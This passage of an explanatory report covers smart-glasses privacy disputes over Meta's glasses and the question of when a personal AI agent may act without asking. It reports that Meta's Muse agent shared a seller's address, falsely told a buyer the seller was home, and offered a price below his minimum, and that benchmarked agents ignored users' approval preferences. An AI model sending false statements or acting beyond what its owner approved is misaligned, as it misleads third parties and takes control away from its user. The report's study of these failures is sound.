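A recording light has to be visible, come on whenever the device is sensing, and be hard to defeat. The Hamburg investigators found failures in all three. On the first-generation glasses, the light glowed only dimly when the wearer asked Meta AI a question. On the second generation, it did not come on when the wearer asked the assistant about her surroundings. On both, the light was essentially invisible outdoors or in direct sunlight, and indoors only people who stood close and looked straight at the frame could see it.

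Meta says the camera on its glasses switches off if something covers the recording light. Certain stickers and paints got around this by hiding the glow while letting enough room light reach the sensor. The glasses checked for a cover only when a video started, so a wearer could then cover the light and keep filming. The tests do not establish how the third-generation glasses behave.

The G7 authorities report that some regulators doubt indicator lights in general, because no one has tested them thoroughly enough in the field to prove that the public notices them. Anu Talus, who chairs the EDPB, wants signals that are "hard to ignore", such as bright lights, sounds, notifications on nearby phones or distinctive designs. According to the law firm A&O Shearman's *European Data Protection Board (EDPB) Releases Smart Glasses Statement* (2026), the board also wants these signals to be on by default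 and difficult to disable.

Each of these signals can fail too. A chime reaches people who are looking elsewhere, but not in a loud bar, and it means nothing to someone who has never heard it. A notification reaches only people whose phones can receive it. Even a perfect light shows only that a device is recording, not who will see the recording or whether a company will train a model on it.

### Why the wearer cannot agree for other people

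When the journalist turns on her wristband at breakfast, she accepts a risk to her privacy in return for a service, while her friend bears a similar risk without getting the service. Consent is permission for something that would otherwise wrong the person giving it, so the journalist cannot consent for her friend.

The wearer can easily ask for consent at a breakfast table. A&O Shearman notes that the EDPB does not accept consent given after a recording, so she has to ask first. PPC Land describes a 2025 ruling by the EU's highest court, in a case about body cameras and a Swedish transit authority, that people must learn who is filming and why when the data is collected. On a train, she cannot realistically ask everyone, and the G7 authorities concede that getting consent from people in the background can be practically impossible. Her remaining options there are to have the device sense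 less or nothing.

Providers often rely on terms of service, which bystanders have never accepted. Biometric Update's *Meta defeats California voiceprint suit as judge finds data use authorized* reports that in September a federal judge in California dismissed a claim that Meta had taken voiceprints from Facebook and Messenger users. The judge reasoned that the plaintiff had agreed to terms that allowed Meta to use voice recordings to identify people. The ruling covers one claim under one state's computer-crime law and does not involve smart glasses, but its reasoning would give Meta little defense against a claim by someone who never accepted the terms.

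Agreeing to one use also does not mean agreeing to another. Suppose the friend lets the journalist's wristband transcribe their conversation so that it can add Thursday's meeting to the calendar. She knows roughly what the transcript will contain, and she could read and correct it. Emotion analysis produces something she never said, such as a judgement that she sounded resentful, and she has no obvious way to dispute it. Amazon says its Bee wristband identifies changes in the wearer's relationships, and a conclusion about the journalist's friendship is also a conclusion about her friend.

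A provider can design an assistant to prevent some analysis of mood. Before Siri Recap sends text to the cloud, the iPhone removes content that suggests the tone of the conversation, which leaves less to analyse for mood. The G7 authorities warn that motion sensors can also reveal the wearer's mood, so turning off the microphone would not be enough to prevent such inferences. They add that a company needs proper legal grounds for reusing recordings to improve its AI.

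Training is harder to undo than transcription or emotion analysis. The Hamburg regulator warns that personal data can become embedded in a model, which may sometimes reproduce it later. Since May 2025, Meta has trained on European users' interactions with its AI unless they object. Bystanders can object too, but only through a more cumbersome process that does not cover earlier data. A wearer who wants to respect the people around her should therefore switch training off before using the device near them, and ask them separately about transcription and emotion analysis.

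### Bans and lawsuits

Some places now restrict or ban smart glasses rather than rely on wearers' judgement. Courts in England, Wales and New York state have banned them, according to CNA's *Dutch groups ask court to halt Meta smart glasses sales*, and British cinemas are introducing restrictions over privacy and piracy. Eunews reports that fears of people recording testimony or photographing witnesses prompted restrictions in the UK. Some exam rooms also restrict the glasses. Norway's position is less clear. In October, Cybernews' *EU privacy watchdog raises concerns over privacy risks of smart glasses* described a temporary ban in parks, schools, hospitals and playgrounds, but in late November CNA described Norway's restrictions as proposed.

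A venue ban means bystanders don't have to notice a recording light, and it protects people who can't leave, such as witnesses. But staff have to recognise smart glasses, which makers design to look ordinary. A ban also applies to blind visitors who use the camera to find their way, so a venue needs a way to make exceptions.

The lawsuits against Meta were unresolved in early December. In the largest US case, more than 70 people who bought, used or were recorded by Meta's AI glasses allege that the company exposed intimate footage to reviewers abroad. One plaintiff says his glasses, left on a bathroom counter, photographed his family bathing. The plaintiffs amended the complaint in late August, and it now includes claims on behalf of people who never agreed to be recorded (Berg, 2026, *Meta AI Glasses Privacy Suit Expands To Add Bystander Class*). Meta disputes the allegations. A proposed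 class action from October alleges that the glasses recorded a user's conversations when he had not said the trigger words (Varona, 2026, *Meta Glasses Record Convos Without Being Asked, Suit Says*).

Another proposed class action, in Illinois, concerns NameTag, a feature Meta has explored that would let wearers identify people by their faces. The plaintiffs allege that Meta trained it on photos from Facebook and Instagram. In November Meta asked a judge to dismiss what appears to be the same case. It argued that the plaintiffs cannot show it used their particular photos, and that having a financial services subsidiary exempts it from the state's biometric privacy law, according to *Meta Looks To Toss Facial Data AI Training Claims* (Bott, 2026). Meta has not released NameTag and says it is not building a universal face database. PPC Land notes that in June the Electronic Frontier Foundation,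 a digital rights group, and the magazine *Wired* found that face recognition software in the glasses could identify people the wearer had met before. Meta then changed the software. In its own tests, the Hamburg regulator could not confirm that any such function was active.

In Amsterdam, consumer and digital rights groups asked a court on 26 November to halt sales of Meta's smart glasses in the Netherlands until the company complies with privacy law. They want penalties of €100,000 a day for each defendant, up to €100 million. CNA expected a decision in mid-December. The Dutch privacy regulator has advised people not to buy smart glasses. Two days before the hearing, Germany's consumer federation announced its own legal action.

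### Whether a trigger and a light are enough

Meta's defence is that the wearer starts a capture and a light makes it obvious. The Hamburg tests partly support the claim about the trigger. "Hey Meta" worked almost only when the wearer said it, and the rare false starts were set off by similar words such as "metamorphosis". One plaintiff in the California case alleges that his glasses activated falsely twice a day. Both could be true, because a laboratory test could easily miss something that happens twice in a 12-hour day. Even a faultless trigger establishes only that the wearer meant to record, not whether anyone else agreed.

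The claim about the light is weaker, given how the light performed in sunlight and during AI questions. Alex Himel, Meta's vice president of wearables, has compared the protests to the uproar over the first camera phones, according to Cybernews' *Dutch group sues Meta after it refuses to alter its "spy glasses"* (2026). But someone filming with a phone usually has to hold it up, and people nearby have learned to recognize that as a sign of filming. Glasses remove this cue, and the light is a weak substitute.

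Meta's lawyer also told the Dutch court that a provider can't answer for every deliberate misuse. That is a fair objection to a sales ban, since a determined voyeur could buy another brand. But it doesn't apply to the second-generation light, which stays off when a wearer asks the assistant an ordinary question. That isn't misuse, and the wearer can't change how Meta designed the light. Meta could make the light come on whenever the camera does, without making the glasses less useful to blind wearers. The Dutch consumers' association is asking for changes to the glasses and their default settings as well as a halt to sales, and a court could order the changes without halting sales.

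## Deciding what the assistant may do without asking

When the journalist's friend suggests meeting on Thursday, the assistant can put the meeting in her calendar, ask whether she wants it there, or do nothing. Somebody has to decide in advance which it will do, since she isn't giving it instructions at that moment. The clearest rule for this comes from *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999), which predates these devices and describes LookOut, a Microsoft research program that worked alongside the Outlook email software.

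Each time a user opened an email, LookOut estimated how likely she was to want to schedule something because of it. Depending on the estimate, it did nothing, asked her, or opened her calendar and filled in an appointment, which it left on the screen for her to correct and save. Today's assistants can also send the invitation, so a wrong guess can do much more harm, but the same reasoning applies.

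### When to ask and when to go ahead

Let p be the probability that the person wants the act. Suppose a wanted act is worth 1 to her, an unwanted act does harm h, and doing nothing counts as 0. Asking her a question subtracts 0.2 for the interruption, whatever she answers. These numbers are invented, and Horvitz's version allows a different value for each outcome.

| Choice | If she wants the act | If she doesn't | Expected value |
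|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ask first | 1 − 0.2 | −0.2 | p − 0.2 |
| Act | 1 | −h | p − (1 − p)h |

Asking beats doing nothing when p − 0.2 > 0, or p > 0.2. Acting without asking beats asking when p − (1 − p)h > p − 0.2, which simplifies to (1 − p)h < 0.2, or p > 1 − 0.2/h. So the assistant should skip the question only if the expected harm of being wrong, (1 − p)h, is smaller than the bother of asking, 0.2.

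An unwanted reminder to buy milk is a small nuisance (h = 0.5). The assistant should stay silent if the probability that the user wants the reminder is below 0.2, ask if it is between 0.2 and 0.6, and set the reminder without asking if it is above 0.6. Giving the user's home address to a stranger against her wishes is far more harmful (h = 100). The lower threshold is still 0.2, but the upper one rises to 0.998, so the assistant would have to be right 499 times out of 500 to act without asking.

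For trivial acts, where h is 0.25 or less, the middle range disappears and asking is never the best choice, because the question is as much of a nuisance as the mistake. By this rule, an assistant that asks permission to fetch the weather forecast is badly designed, even if asking seems careful.

The values also change with the situation. Horvitz notes that an unwanted act is worse when the user is concentrating on something else, which raises the threshold for acting. Failing to act is worse when she is in a hurry, which lowers it. Suppose the journalist is driving, and the penalty for asking her a question rises to 0.6. The threshold for giving out her address without asking then drops from 0.998 to 0.994, just when she is least able to notice a mistake.

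An assistant can wait to ask when the user is busy. Horvitz's team found that people spent more time on longer messages before opening the calendar, so they had LookOut delay its offers according to message length. If the user ignored a question, LookOut withdrew it and did nothing. When an action could do serious harm and the user is busy, the assistant should ask later and never go ahead without an answer.

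### What the rule takes for granted

This arithmetic assumes that the person answers correctly. Suppose she approves one unwanted request in ten out of habit. For the address, at p = 0.9, asking would be worth 0.7 if she made no such mistakes. Her mistakes subtract 0.1 × 0.1 × 100 = 1, which lowers the value to −0.3, so the assistant would do better to neither ask nor act. How often people make these mistakes depends a good deal on how the request reaches them.

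It also assumes that p is right. LookOut learned from about 1,000 emails, half of them relevant to scheduling, and had to predict only one kind of wish. An assistant that follows someone through the day has to predict hundreds, many of them rare. Being 95% sure that p is at least 0.998 takes about 1,500 cases in a row without an error, and most people give out their home address too rarely to supply that many. Jung, Yoon and colleagues (2026) add in *When Should an AI Act?* that the same observable scene can mean different things to the person in it. A living room may be her own or a friend's, and she may want different things from an assistant in each. Their model is conceptual and they haven't tested it, but the difficulty is real for a device that infers wishes from a microphone.

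The harm term, h, includes only the harms that someone puts into it. Horvitz weighs the value of an act to the user, so if the assistant passes on what a friend said about her own health, h omits the harm to the friend unless someone adds it.

LookOut let users set the values themselves, or just the two thresholds. Few people would want to do that for every kind of act, but they can judge fairly well how bad a mistake would be, and much better than software can judge what they want. This is a reason to sort acts by possible harm in advance.

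### A procedure for sorting acts

The procedure sorts acts into the three intervention depths, which Oh, Do and colleagues (2026), in *Foundations of Proactive Agents*, call prepare, suggest and execute. Whoever sets up an assistant can take each kind of act through four steps:

1. If the person can undo the act completely by herself, and it affects nobody else, let the assistant execute it and record it.
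2. Otherwise, picture the worst likely version of the act and not the usual one. If that could cost her money she would miss, or endanger anyone's safety, health, job or privacy, the assistant may only suggest it, every time.
3. If the worst version is minor, the assistant may execute the act within written limits: an amount per act and per month, named recipients or shops, the kind of content, and an end date. Anything outside the limits goes back to being a suggestion.
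4. If it is doubtful whether she wants the act at all, the assistant prepares the material and leaves it until she asks or has time to look.

Here is how some acts from the journalist's week would come out.

| Act | Can she undo it? | Worst likely result | Who else it affects | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Archive a newsletter | Yes | She misses an offer | Nobody | Execute |
| Tell her sister she is running late | No | A confused sister | One named person | Execute within limits |
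| Reorder printer paper | Mostly, by returning it | A small sum tied up | One named shop | Execute within limits |
| Send the magazine its invoice | No, only correct it | A wrong amount and an annoyed client | The magazine | Suggest |
| Move a dental appointment | Often not, since the old slot goes | Weeks without treatment | The clinic | Suggest |
| Give out her home address | No | A stranger at the door | Her household | Suggest |
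| Plan a birthday party nobody mentioned | Yes | Wasted work | Nobody yet | Prepare |

The last row follows Horvitz's advice to prefer "doing less" but doing it correctly when the user's goal is uncertain. When LookOut couldn't find a date in an email, it opened the calendar at the likely week and left the rest to the user. But preparation may involve reading private messages, and somebody has to review the result.

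Assistants also carry out tasks as a series of steps, and steps that are harmless individually can add up to a commitment. An assistant exchanging messages about a second-hand bicycle might answer a question, agree that Tuesday suits, and a few messages later have made a promise to a stranger. The person setting the limits should therefore classify the whole task by the most harmful step it could include, or make the assistant stop and ask before that step.

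Most of what an agent does in a day is reading and searching, and nearly all of that passes at the first step. The procedure still creates more requests than a loose setting would, and some people will find it too cautious. But the remaining requests are few and concern things that matter, which gives them the best chance of being read.

Shao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale*, use similar tests to rate the stakes of a piece of work: how far it can be reversed, who outside will see it, and how large its impact is. They applied these tests to 249,834 conversations on Anthropic's Claude website from spring 2026 and sorted the work into four tiers. Of the conversations they could assess, 56% reached the top two tiers, "consequential" and "high stakes". In legal and financial matters, about 24% were high stakes. So people already give AI a good deal of work with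 much higher stakes than the work in the first row of the table.

People also took more care as the stakes rose, using the AI's output unchanged in 21% of the lowest-tier conversations and 13% of the highest-tier ones. But these were chats, where the person could change the text before acting on it herself. She doesn't have that chance when the assistant sends the text.

In the same study, the researchers had a small Claude model label the conversations, and on the first trial its labels matched their own only 56% of the time. They rewrote the instructions until it agreed with them on every sampled conversation, ten for each attribute. A model can learn to sort, but its first attempt is unreliable, so someone has to check it. Limits on amounts and recipients are easier to trust because ordinary software can enforce them.

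### Other schemes for dividing up the work

Several published schemes set different limits on what an assistant may do without asking. *When an AI Agent Says 'I Agree,' Who's Consenting?* (Rida, 2025) distinguishes four levels of delegation. At the first, the agent fills a shopping cart or drafts a text, and the person confirms. At the second, it does routine tasks such as renewing a subscription, within a spending cap or a list of approved services. At the third, it books, buys and sometimes signs on someone's behalf, with an authority that other parties can verify. At the fourth, it carries out a whole chain of tasks, from comparing offers to forwarding the invoice, within budgets and approved lists and with a kill switch.

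Rida's lower levels match the procedure above fairly well, but they rank agents by how much they do, while the procedure ranks acts by how much damage they can do. Renewing a subscription is routine, but the money for a year's renewal of an expensive one may be hard to get back. Rida also gives the seller a role. A European digital identity wallet could carry a statement that the agent may spend up to €100 for a named person, and the shop could check it before accepting an order. This would give the owner a second check, since a spending cap stored only in the assistant protects her only as long as the assistant obeys it.

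Regulators classify AI by how it is used. In *Good Intentions, Risky Inventions*, Constantinides, Bogucka and colleagues (2024) used the language model GPT-4 to generate 138 uses of AI on phones and wearables and classify each under the EU's AI Act. It classified 80 as high-risk. Reviewers with technical and legal backgrounds found the method more than 85% accurate. The description of each use gives its field, its purpose, the AI capability involved, who operates it and whom it is about. Stating whom it is about is valuable because it brings in people other than the wearer.

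These risk classes help a company decide whether to offer a feature and with what safeguards, but they are too coarse for deciding which actions the assistant should ask about first. Selling a used keyboard isn't a high-risk use under the Act, yet a message sent during the sale can reveal where someone lives. A high-risk health feature also does many things, such as drawing a chart, that nobody needs to approve.

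The standing mandate is the scheme closest to an always-on assistant. Ferreira (2026), in *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, starts from what he calls the activation problem, which is whether a situation calls for any behaviour at all, and if so whether to act, ask, monitor, defer or deliberately refrain. In his example, an agent notices three things at once: a critical system at work has raised a warning, the family is exchanging messages about a school event, and the user hasn't moved for hours. The warning should come first, but if the messages said that a child was on the way to hospital, they should come first instead. An agent that interrupted the user about all three would have failed, even though it had noticed everything.

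Horvitz's rule handles one possible act at a time, so it gives an agent little guidance on how to order three acts. Ferreira also treats permission as something that lasts and that the person can revoke. He separates it from ownership, which he defines as the power to keep the agent running or shut it down. When Meta runs Muse on its own servers for a user, the user can withdraw her permission and Meta can switch the agent off, and neither power replaces the other. Ferreira's paper is purely theoretical, but it is useful in practice as a reminder to ask how long any permission lasts and who can end it.

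### How often agents get the depth right

Oh and colleagues have tested whether current agents can follow such preferences. Their testbed, Proactivity-Gym, has 124 tasks across ten scenarios, each simulating seven to ten days of someone's life with calendars, messages and deadlines. Every scenario has three versions of the user, who differ in how much they delegate. In a shopping scenario, one version wants to be asked before the agent even saves a purchase plan, another lets the agent save the plan but not buy, and the third allows one specified purchase of £160. All three want to approve any later refund claim. The researchers tested 23 combinations of nine models and three kinds of agent software.

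Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 did best, choosing the depth its user wanted in 52.4% of tasks averaged over two kinds of software, and in 54.3% with the better of the two. The weakest pairing of model and software reached 35.5%. The quality of an agent's work correlated only weakly with how well it matched the user's preferred depth (r = 0.34). The main runs had the models' extended reasoning switched off. Turning it up on OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Sol raised its score for quality of work from 50.0 to 58.9 out of 100, but raised its match with preferred depth only from 51.2% to 53.9%.

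The agents very often did too little. When the user had delegated an act, they made no valid attempt to carry it out in 77% of cases, and even Opus 5 made none in 46%. Some of these failures probably came from inability rather than caution, since the smallest models struggled to use the tools at all. Whatever the cause, a person can't rely on an agent to work out from her history how far it should go. She has to be able to set that limit, and software outside the model has to enforce it.

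Thirty students and professionals then read written logs of a simulated agent's week and rated how much they would trust it. In one log, the user of a language-class app asks the agent to check with her before adding any review session. On day 2 the agent asks, she agrees, and it adds the session. On day 4 it adds one without asking and tells her afterward. The slot is free and the details are right.

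Across the logs, trust fell by an average of 1.86 points on a five-point scale when an agent that had followed the user's preference stopped doing so. That average covers both agents that acted without approval and agents that asked for it after the user had told them to go ahead. When an agent went back to behaving as asked, trust rose by 1.27. In the logs where an agent acted well, then badly, then well again, trust started at 4.43 and ended at 3.43, although participants rated the last act as entirely appropriate. One participant wrote, "There is no guarantee it will not repeat the earlier behavior."

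The participants were familiar with AI and were imagining themselves as someone else, so trust may not fall by the same amount when an owner's own calendar is changed. A fall in trust also isn't bad in itself, since an agent that has ignored an instruction deserves less trust. The study does show that people still care whether they were asked, even when the results are correct.

It also suggests that asking unnecessarily is a better mistake than acting without approval. Participants sometimes had to choose between an agent that followed the user's preference but left the work slightly incomplete and one that completed the work but ignored the preference. When the user had required approval, participants chose the incomplete agent 68.3% of the time. When the user had told the agent to go ahead without asking, they chose it only 15% of the time, and mostly accepted an unnecessary question to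 get the better work. That supports starting a new assistant at "suggest" and giving it more freedom later. However, one participant stopped trusting an agent that asked twice after the user had told it not to.

In the responses, 97.8% accepted help that the agent had prepared overnight and that needed corrections in the morning, while 26.7% accepted correct help that competed with what the user was doing. Even when immediate help required only a ten-minute review and threatened no deadline, 64.4% preferred to have it done overnight. One participant who disagreed pointed out that people can't correct an agent while they are asleep. That is a good reason to have the agent prepare work at night and carry it out during the day.

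### The keyboard sale

In late September 2026 Matt Robb, who reviews consumer technology in Toronto, let Meta's agent Muse sell a Logitech keyboard he had listed on Facebook Marketplace for CA$15. NDTV Profit's *Facebook Marketplace Mishap* reconstructs the evening from screenshots he posted. A buyer got in touch and received messages from Robb's account agreeing to a pickup and giving the location. The buyer replied that he would be there between 8 and 10 that night.

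The buyer reached the building at about 9:15 and sent several messages, but nobody came down. At 9:27 an automatic reply from Robb's account told him "Yep I'm here!", although Robb wasn't available and didn't know that anyone was coming. At 9:38 the buyer left, upset, and gave Robb a negative rating. Muse then sent him an apology in Robb's name. It told Robb only after that, according to SMARTmania's Czech report, *Chtěl prodat klávesnici, místo toho měl cizince u vchodu*. Robb told Muse to check with him before agreeing to any pickup, and it said it would.

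Robb first said that he had approved neither the price nor the sharing of his address. After going through the records with Meta, he added that Muse had let him choose during setup between one-time and permanent permission for it to message people interested in his listings, and he had chosen "Allow Always". The messages followed a template that contained the pickup address, which he had typed in himself. He had still expected Muse to check with him before accepting an offer. According to SMARTmania, Meta's review found no breach of its privacy rules, and Robb says the company promised to explain the permission more clearly.

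This account comes mostly from Robb and his screenshots, and Meta has not published a log. As far as is known, no one broke in and Muse did not get around its permissions. Meta counts sending messages among the sensitive actions that Muse needs permission for, and Robb had given that permission in advance for all messages. Each damaging step was a message, whether it accepted an offer, gave out an address, agreed on a time or claimed to be at home. Mint's *Meta Muse AI shares user's address on marketplace* describes a gap between permission for a task and approval of the acts within it.

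Under the 1999 rule, a permanent permission has the same effect as setting p to 1 for everything it covers. That was close to the truth for "tell buyers the keyboard is still available" and for "give my address to a buyer whose offer I have accepted", which is why Robb put the address in the template. The error was treating "give my address to a buyer before I have seen his offer" the same way. The two address messages could have identical wording, but one was unwanted because of when in the sale it was sent, which the permission didn't specify.

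The procedure above assigns different depths to different parts of the errand. Muse could have answered questions about the keyboard by itself and accepted any price above a minimum that Robb had set. It should only have suggested to Robb that he share his address and agree to a pickup time, because he couldn't take back the address once it was sent and had to be home for the pickup. The reply "Yep I'm here!" doesn't belong at any depth, because the software had no way of checking whether it was true, and permission to send it wouldn't have made it true.

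Price limits are the simplest of these safeguards, but even they can fail. When selling another item, Muse apparently suggested to a buyer that Robb would take $100 less than his minimum, according to the Associated Press account in the Los Angeles Times, *He let Meta's AI agent sell a keyboard*. Meta acknowledged the error but did not explain it. A limit that exists only in the agent's instructions can fail this way. A separate program that compares the price in each outgoing message with the owner's limit would be much more likely to catch the error.

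Meta does run a separate checker, called Sentinel. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) reported at the launch that Sentinel reviews each act Muse proposes and allows it, blocks it or sends it to the user for approval. Users can limit a permission to one task, service, transaction or period. Meta's executives told Axios that Muse doesn't ask about everything because people would start to approve requests by reflex. That is a sound reason, and the keyboard sale doesn't refute it. But a checker that compares acts with the permissions a user has granted will let through whatever a broad permission covers.

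By November Meta was describing the rules more plainly. Its *Muse Now Available in the UK* (2026) says that purchases need approval every time, that users can choose how long other permissions last, and that "each yes covers only what you approved". An end date would have helped Robb if he had set his permission to expire before the buyer wrote. The rule on purchases would not have helped, because he was selling. The price was only CA$15, and a rule about spending misses acts whose main harm isn't financial, such as bringing a stranger to the user's door.

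The promise about each yes doesn't settle this either, because "Allow Always" was a yes and the dispute was about what it covered. The set-up screen could have listed the most serious things the permission allowed the assistant to do without asking: accept offers, send your address and agree to pickups. Robb would probably have refused on reading the second. Until providers show such a list, an owner can, before granting a standing permission, write down the worst message or payment it would let through. If she would want to see that message or payment first, the permission is too broad.

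The buyer had no list to read and no setting to change. He couldn't tell from the chat which messages a person had written. Robb has proposed labelling Muse's automatic replies "Sent By Muse". With that label on the 9:27 message, the buyer would at least have known that a program had written that Robb was there. The two men later made up, and the buyer bought something else.

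## Asking for approval, with and without a screen

In the keyboard sale, the assistant needed Robb's approval to give out his address and to agree to a pickup time. An assistant that stops for approval still has to reach a user who may be driving or talking to a friend, and get a considered answer.

### When to check during a longer errand

To bill the magazine, the journalist's agent has to find the article, look up the fee, fill in an invoice, find the right address and send the email. If it asks for her approval after every step, she might as well do the job herself. If it asks only at the end, any mistake in the fee will already be in the invoice and the email.

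Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Users Check?*, first watched eight people use existing AI agents for tasks such as booking travel and turning scanned invoices into a spreadsheet. Most handled mistakes in the same order. To confirm the result, they compared it with what they had asked for. If it looked wrong, they diagnosed the problem by going through the steps from the beginning until they found the first bad one. Then they corrected the agent by telling it what to do instead, and it redid everything from that step on. Seven of the eight disliked having to wait until the end to check.

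The researchers turned this pattern (confirm, diagnose, correct, redo) into a model that schedules checks to take as little time as possible. Let T(i) be the time a person can expect to spend finishing the task once she knows that everything up to step i is right, if she schedules the remaining checks as well as possible. Suppose her next check comes after step j. She spends c on the check itself. If every step since i is right, she carries on from j, which costs T(j). If one is wrong, she looks through the steps after i until she reaches the first mistake, at step m, and spends d on each. The agent then redoes steps m to j, at a cost of r each, and the task resumes from step m − 1. With the same costs at every step, this gives:

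T(i, j) = c + P · T(j) + Σ Q(m) · [(m − i) · d + (j − m + 1) · r + T(m − 1)]

P is the probability that all the steps from i + 1 to j succeed. Q(m) is the probability that step m is the first to fail, and the sum covers every m from i + 1 to j. T(i) is the lowest value of T(i, j) over all choices of j, and T is 0 once she has approved the last step. The time she spends explaining corrections drops out because she has to explain each mistake no matter when she finds it.

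In the paper's example, each of the last two steps succeeds 85% of the time. Checking a step (c), looking at it again after a failure (d) and waiting for the agent to redo it (r) each take one unit of time. When only one step is left, the user checks it, and 15% of the time she has to look at it again, wait for the redo and check the new result. Her expected time is therefore T = 1 + 0.15 × (2 + T), which gives about 1.53 units.

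With both steps taken before a single check, the first step fails 15% of the time, which adds one look, two redone steps and a fresh start. The first step succeeds and the second fails 12.75% of the time, which adds two looks, one redone step and the 1.53 for a single remaining step. So T = 1 + 0.15 × (3 + T) + 0.1275 × (3 + 1.53), which gives 2.39.

If she also checks after the first step, that check adds 1. If the step was right, the rest takes 1.53 on average. If it was wrong, she has to look, redo the step and go through the whole two-step job again, which takes 2 + 2.39. The overall average is 1 + 0.85 × 1.53 + 0.15 × (2 + 2.39) = 2.96. The extra check takes more time than it saves, so a single check at the end is better.

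Zhou and colleagues tested the model's schedules on 48 people, who supervised a simulated agent as it filled a shopping cart, edited an image and played a cooking game. Tasks took 13.54% less time with the scheduled checks than with one check at the end, averaging 229 seconds instead of 265. Of the participants, 39 (81%) preferred the checks along the way, and 77% disagreed that the checks disrupted their work. Each check was 38% quicker because there was less to look over.

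Scheduled checks cut the time by about 29% when the agent went wrong early and by about 2% when it went wrong in the middle, but added 4.5% when it went wrong late. The number of checks matters more than their exact placement. In the researchers' simulations, checks at random points took only slightly longer than the model's schedule, provided there were about as many of them.

The model includes only time, which limits its use for a personal assistant. Suppose the first of the two steps writes an address into a message and the second sends it. A check after both steps would catch a wrong address only after the message had gone. If the harm from that error is expressed as lost time, the same arithmetic favours an extra check between the steps once the harm exceeds about four times the time a check takes. Giving a home address to a stranger is far worse than that. Zhou and colleagues leave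 such harm to future work and suggest mandatory checks before high-stakes actions, however accurate the agent is.

This gap matters more as agents improve. In a simulated 16-step task, the model placed a check after nearly every step when steps succeeded 70% of the time or less, and only one, at the end, when they succeeded 99% of the time. It would also schedule fewer checks for errands that run in the background, because the journalist isn't waiting while her agent redoes an invoice and so loses little time. A very reliable agent working in the background would therefore get a single check, after it had sent the email. The first checks to set are those just before a step that the person can't undo. The model can then place others in between if they save time.

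It also assumes that a person who checks a step sees whether it is right. Each participant completed seven trials, six of which contained a mistake, so they had good reason to look closely. An owner whose assistant is nearly always right has much less reason to. If she would catch only one mistake in seven, the harm has to be at least seven times larger than if she caught every mistake before the extra check is worth her time.

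### Asking what the assistant cannot know

An assistant can also ask because it doesn't know what the person wants. In *Morae*, Peng, Li and colleagues (2025) built a web agent for blind and low-vision people that pauses only when the user's preference is unclear. They first had four people use an ordinary agent for their own errands for a week. The agent reported finishing 484 tasks but finished only 189 correctly. In 182 of the others, the request had left something open. For example, someone asked for a flight without giving a date, or several drinks shared the lowest price and the agent picked one. When the researchers later reviewed a sample of tasks with the participants, in 95% of such cases the participants had never realised they had a choice.

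At each step, Morae generates questions about the request, such as whether more than one item fits it, and answers them from the command, the page and its own earlier actions. If it finds a choice for the user to make, it collects any missing details they need to decide. Then it pauses and lists the options and their differences in a form that a screen reader can read aloud. It finishes essential steps, such as sorting by price, before asking, so that the choice is clear.

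On 256 test tasks, about 60% of Morae's pauses came at the right step, and it paused at about 70% of the moments when it should have. The same underlying model, simply instructed to pause when a preference was unclear, did so at only 19% of them. Newer models may do better than GPT-4o, the one tested, but an owner who tells her assistant to "ask me if you're not sure" shouldn't assume it will ask. The extra pauses also hurt performance on tasks that needed no question, where Morae succeeded 45% of the time and Operator, an agent from OpenAI, 56%.

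Ten blind or low-vision people then used both, along with the ordinary agent. They took longer with Morae than with Operator (129 seconds against 87) but completed more tasks (5.5 against 3.9 on average) and made more choices that matched their preferences. Their choices also varied more, which suggests that they weren't just accepting the first option. A list of three flavours is harder to answer by reflex than a request that needs only a "yes".

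A clear instruction can still be dangerous. "Send my address to the buyer" may be a bad idea, but Morae would have no reason to pause because the preference is clear. An assistant therefore has to ask for approval before harmful acts as well as asking about preferences. One request can sometimes do both. For example, "Send the invoice to the editor or to the accounts department?" lets the journalist choose the recipient and know that an email is about to go out.

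### Asking someone who is walking or talking

Morae's users were sitting at a computer. *Sensible Agent* (Lee, Xia and colleagues, 2025) examined how an assistant on a headset or glasses should ask a question when the user is busy with something else. Forty people each read 24 of 48 short scenes, such as a crowded museum or a hurried trip to a familiar grocery store. For each scene, they wrote what they would want the assistant to offer, then chose how it should ask. People wanted help in 937 of the 960 entries, and the researchers analysed those.

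People preferred a choice of several options in 42% of entries, a yes-or-no question in 36% and a small icon in 22%. In unfamiliar places, half wanted several options. Under time pressure, the preference for yes-or-no questions rose to 48%, and in company, the preference for icons rose to 40%. The same person often wanted a different format for the same activity when the circumstances changed, so a single setting chosen on the first day is unlikely to suit a whole week.

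Lee and colleagues built a prototype that chooses the format and the ways a user can answer based on what it detects around them. The user can say "yes" or hum agreement, nod, hold up one, two or three fingers, or rest their gaze on an option. Ten people compared it with an assistant that they had to instruct by voice. The prototype took longer per exchange (28.5 seconds versus 16.4), but participants rated its mental demand lower (21 out of 100 versus 65). Six of the ten switched to answering with their head or voice when they were holding a dumbbell or ingredients.

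The test also found problems that matter more when the assistant is asking for approval. Five participants found that they could select an option by accident while reading it, so they deliberately looked away. One needed three seconds to work out what an icon meant. Three wanted a sign that the system had registered their answer. All ten participants worked at Google, and the assistant was offering things like menu advice, where a mistaken nod does no harm. The study gives no evidence that nodding is a suitable way to approve a payment.

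*ProAgent* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) examines how often a wearable should offer help. Its system runs on smart glasses and a phone and offers help when its cameras, microphone and motion sensors suggest that the user needs it. Two filters limit these offers. One allows an offer only if successive camera frames stay similar, which suggests that the user is looking at something rather than walking past it. The other drops an offer that closely resembles a recent one. Without the filters, the system made nearly twice as many offers, but its overall accuracy at picking the right moments hardly changed.

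Twenty people recorded 92 hours of their days and marked when they would have welcomed help. On average, they would have accepted it at any point within a 2.8-minute span, so an assistant could wait for a pause in a conversation but could not save its help until evening. When they later rated the help that ProAgent generated from their own recordings, 85% were satisfied and said they would use it. They had not actually been interrupted, though, so the rating is better evidence that the help was useful than that it was unobtrusive.

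They disliked assistants that asked whether they needed help and preferred ones that gave them the bus time or the price. The same should hold for approvals. "Shall I deal with the invoice?" leaves the journalist to guess what she is approving. "Send Clara at the magazine an invoice for £400?" takes about three seconds to say and contains the facts she needs to catch a mistake.

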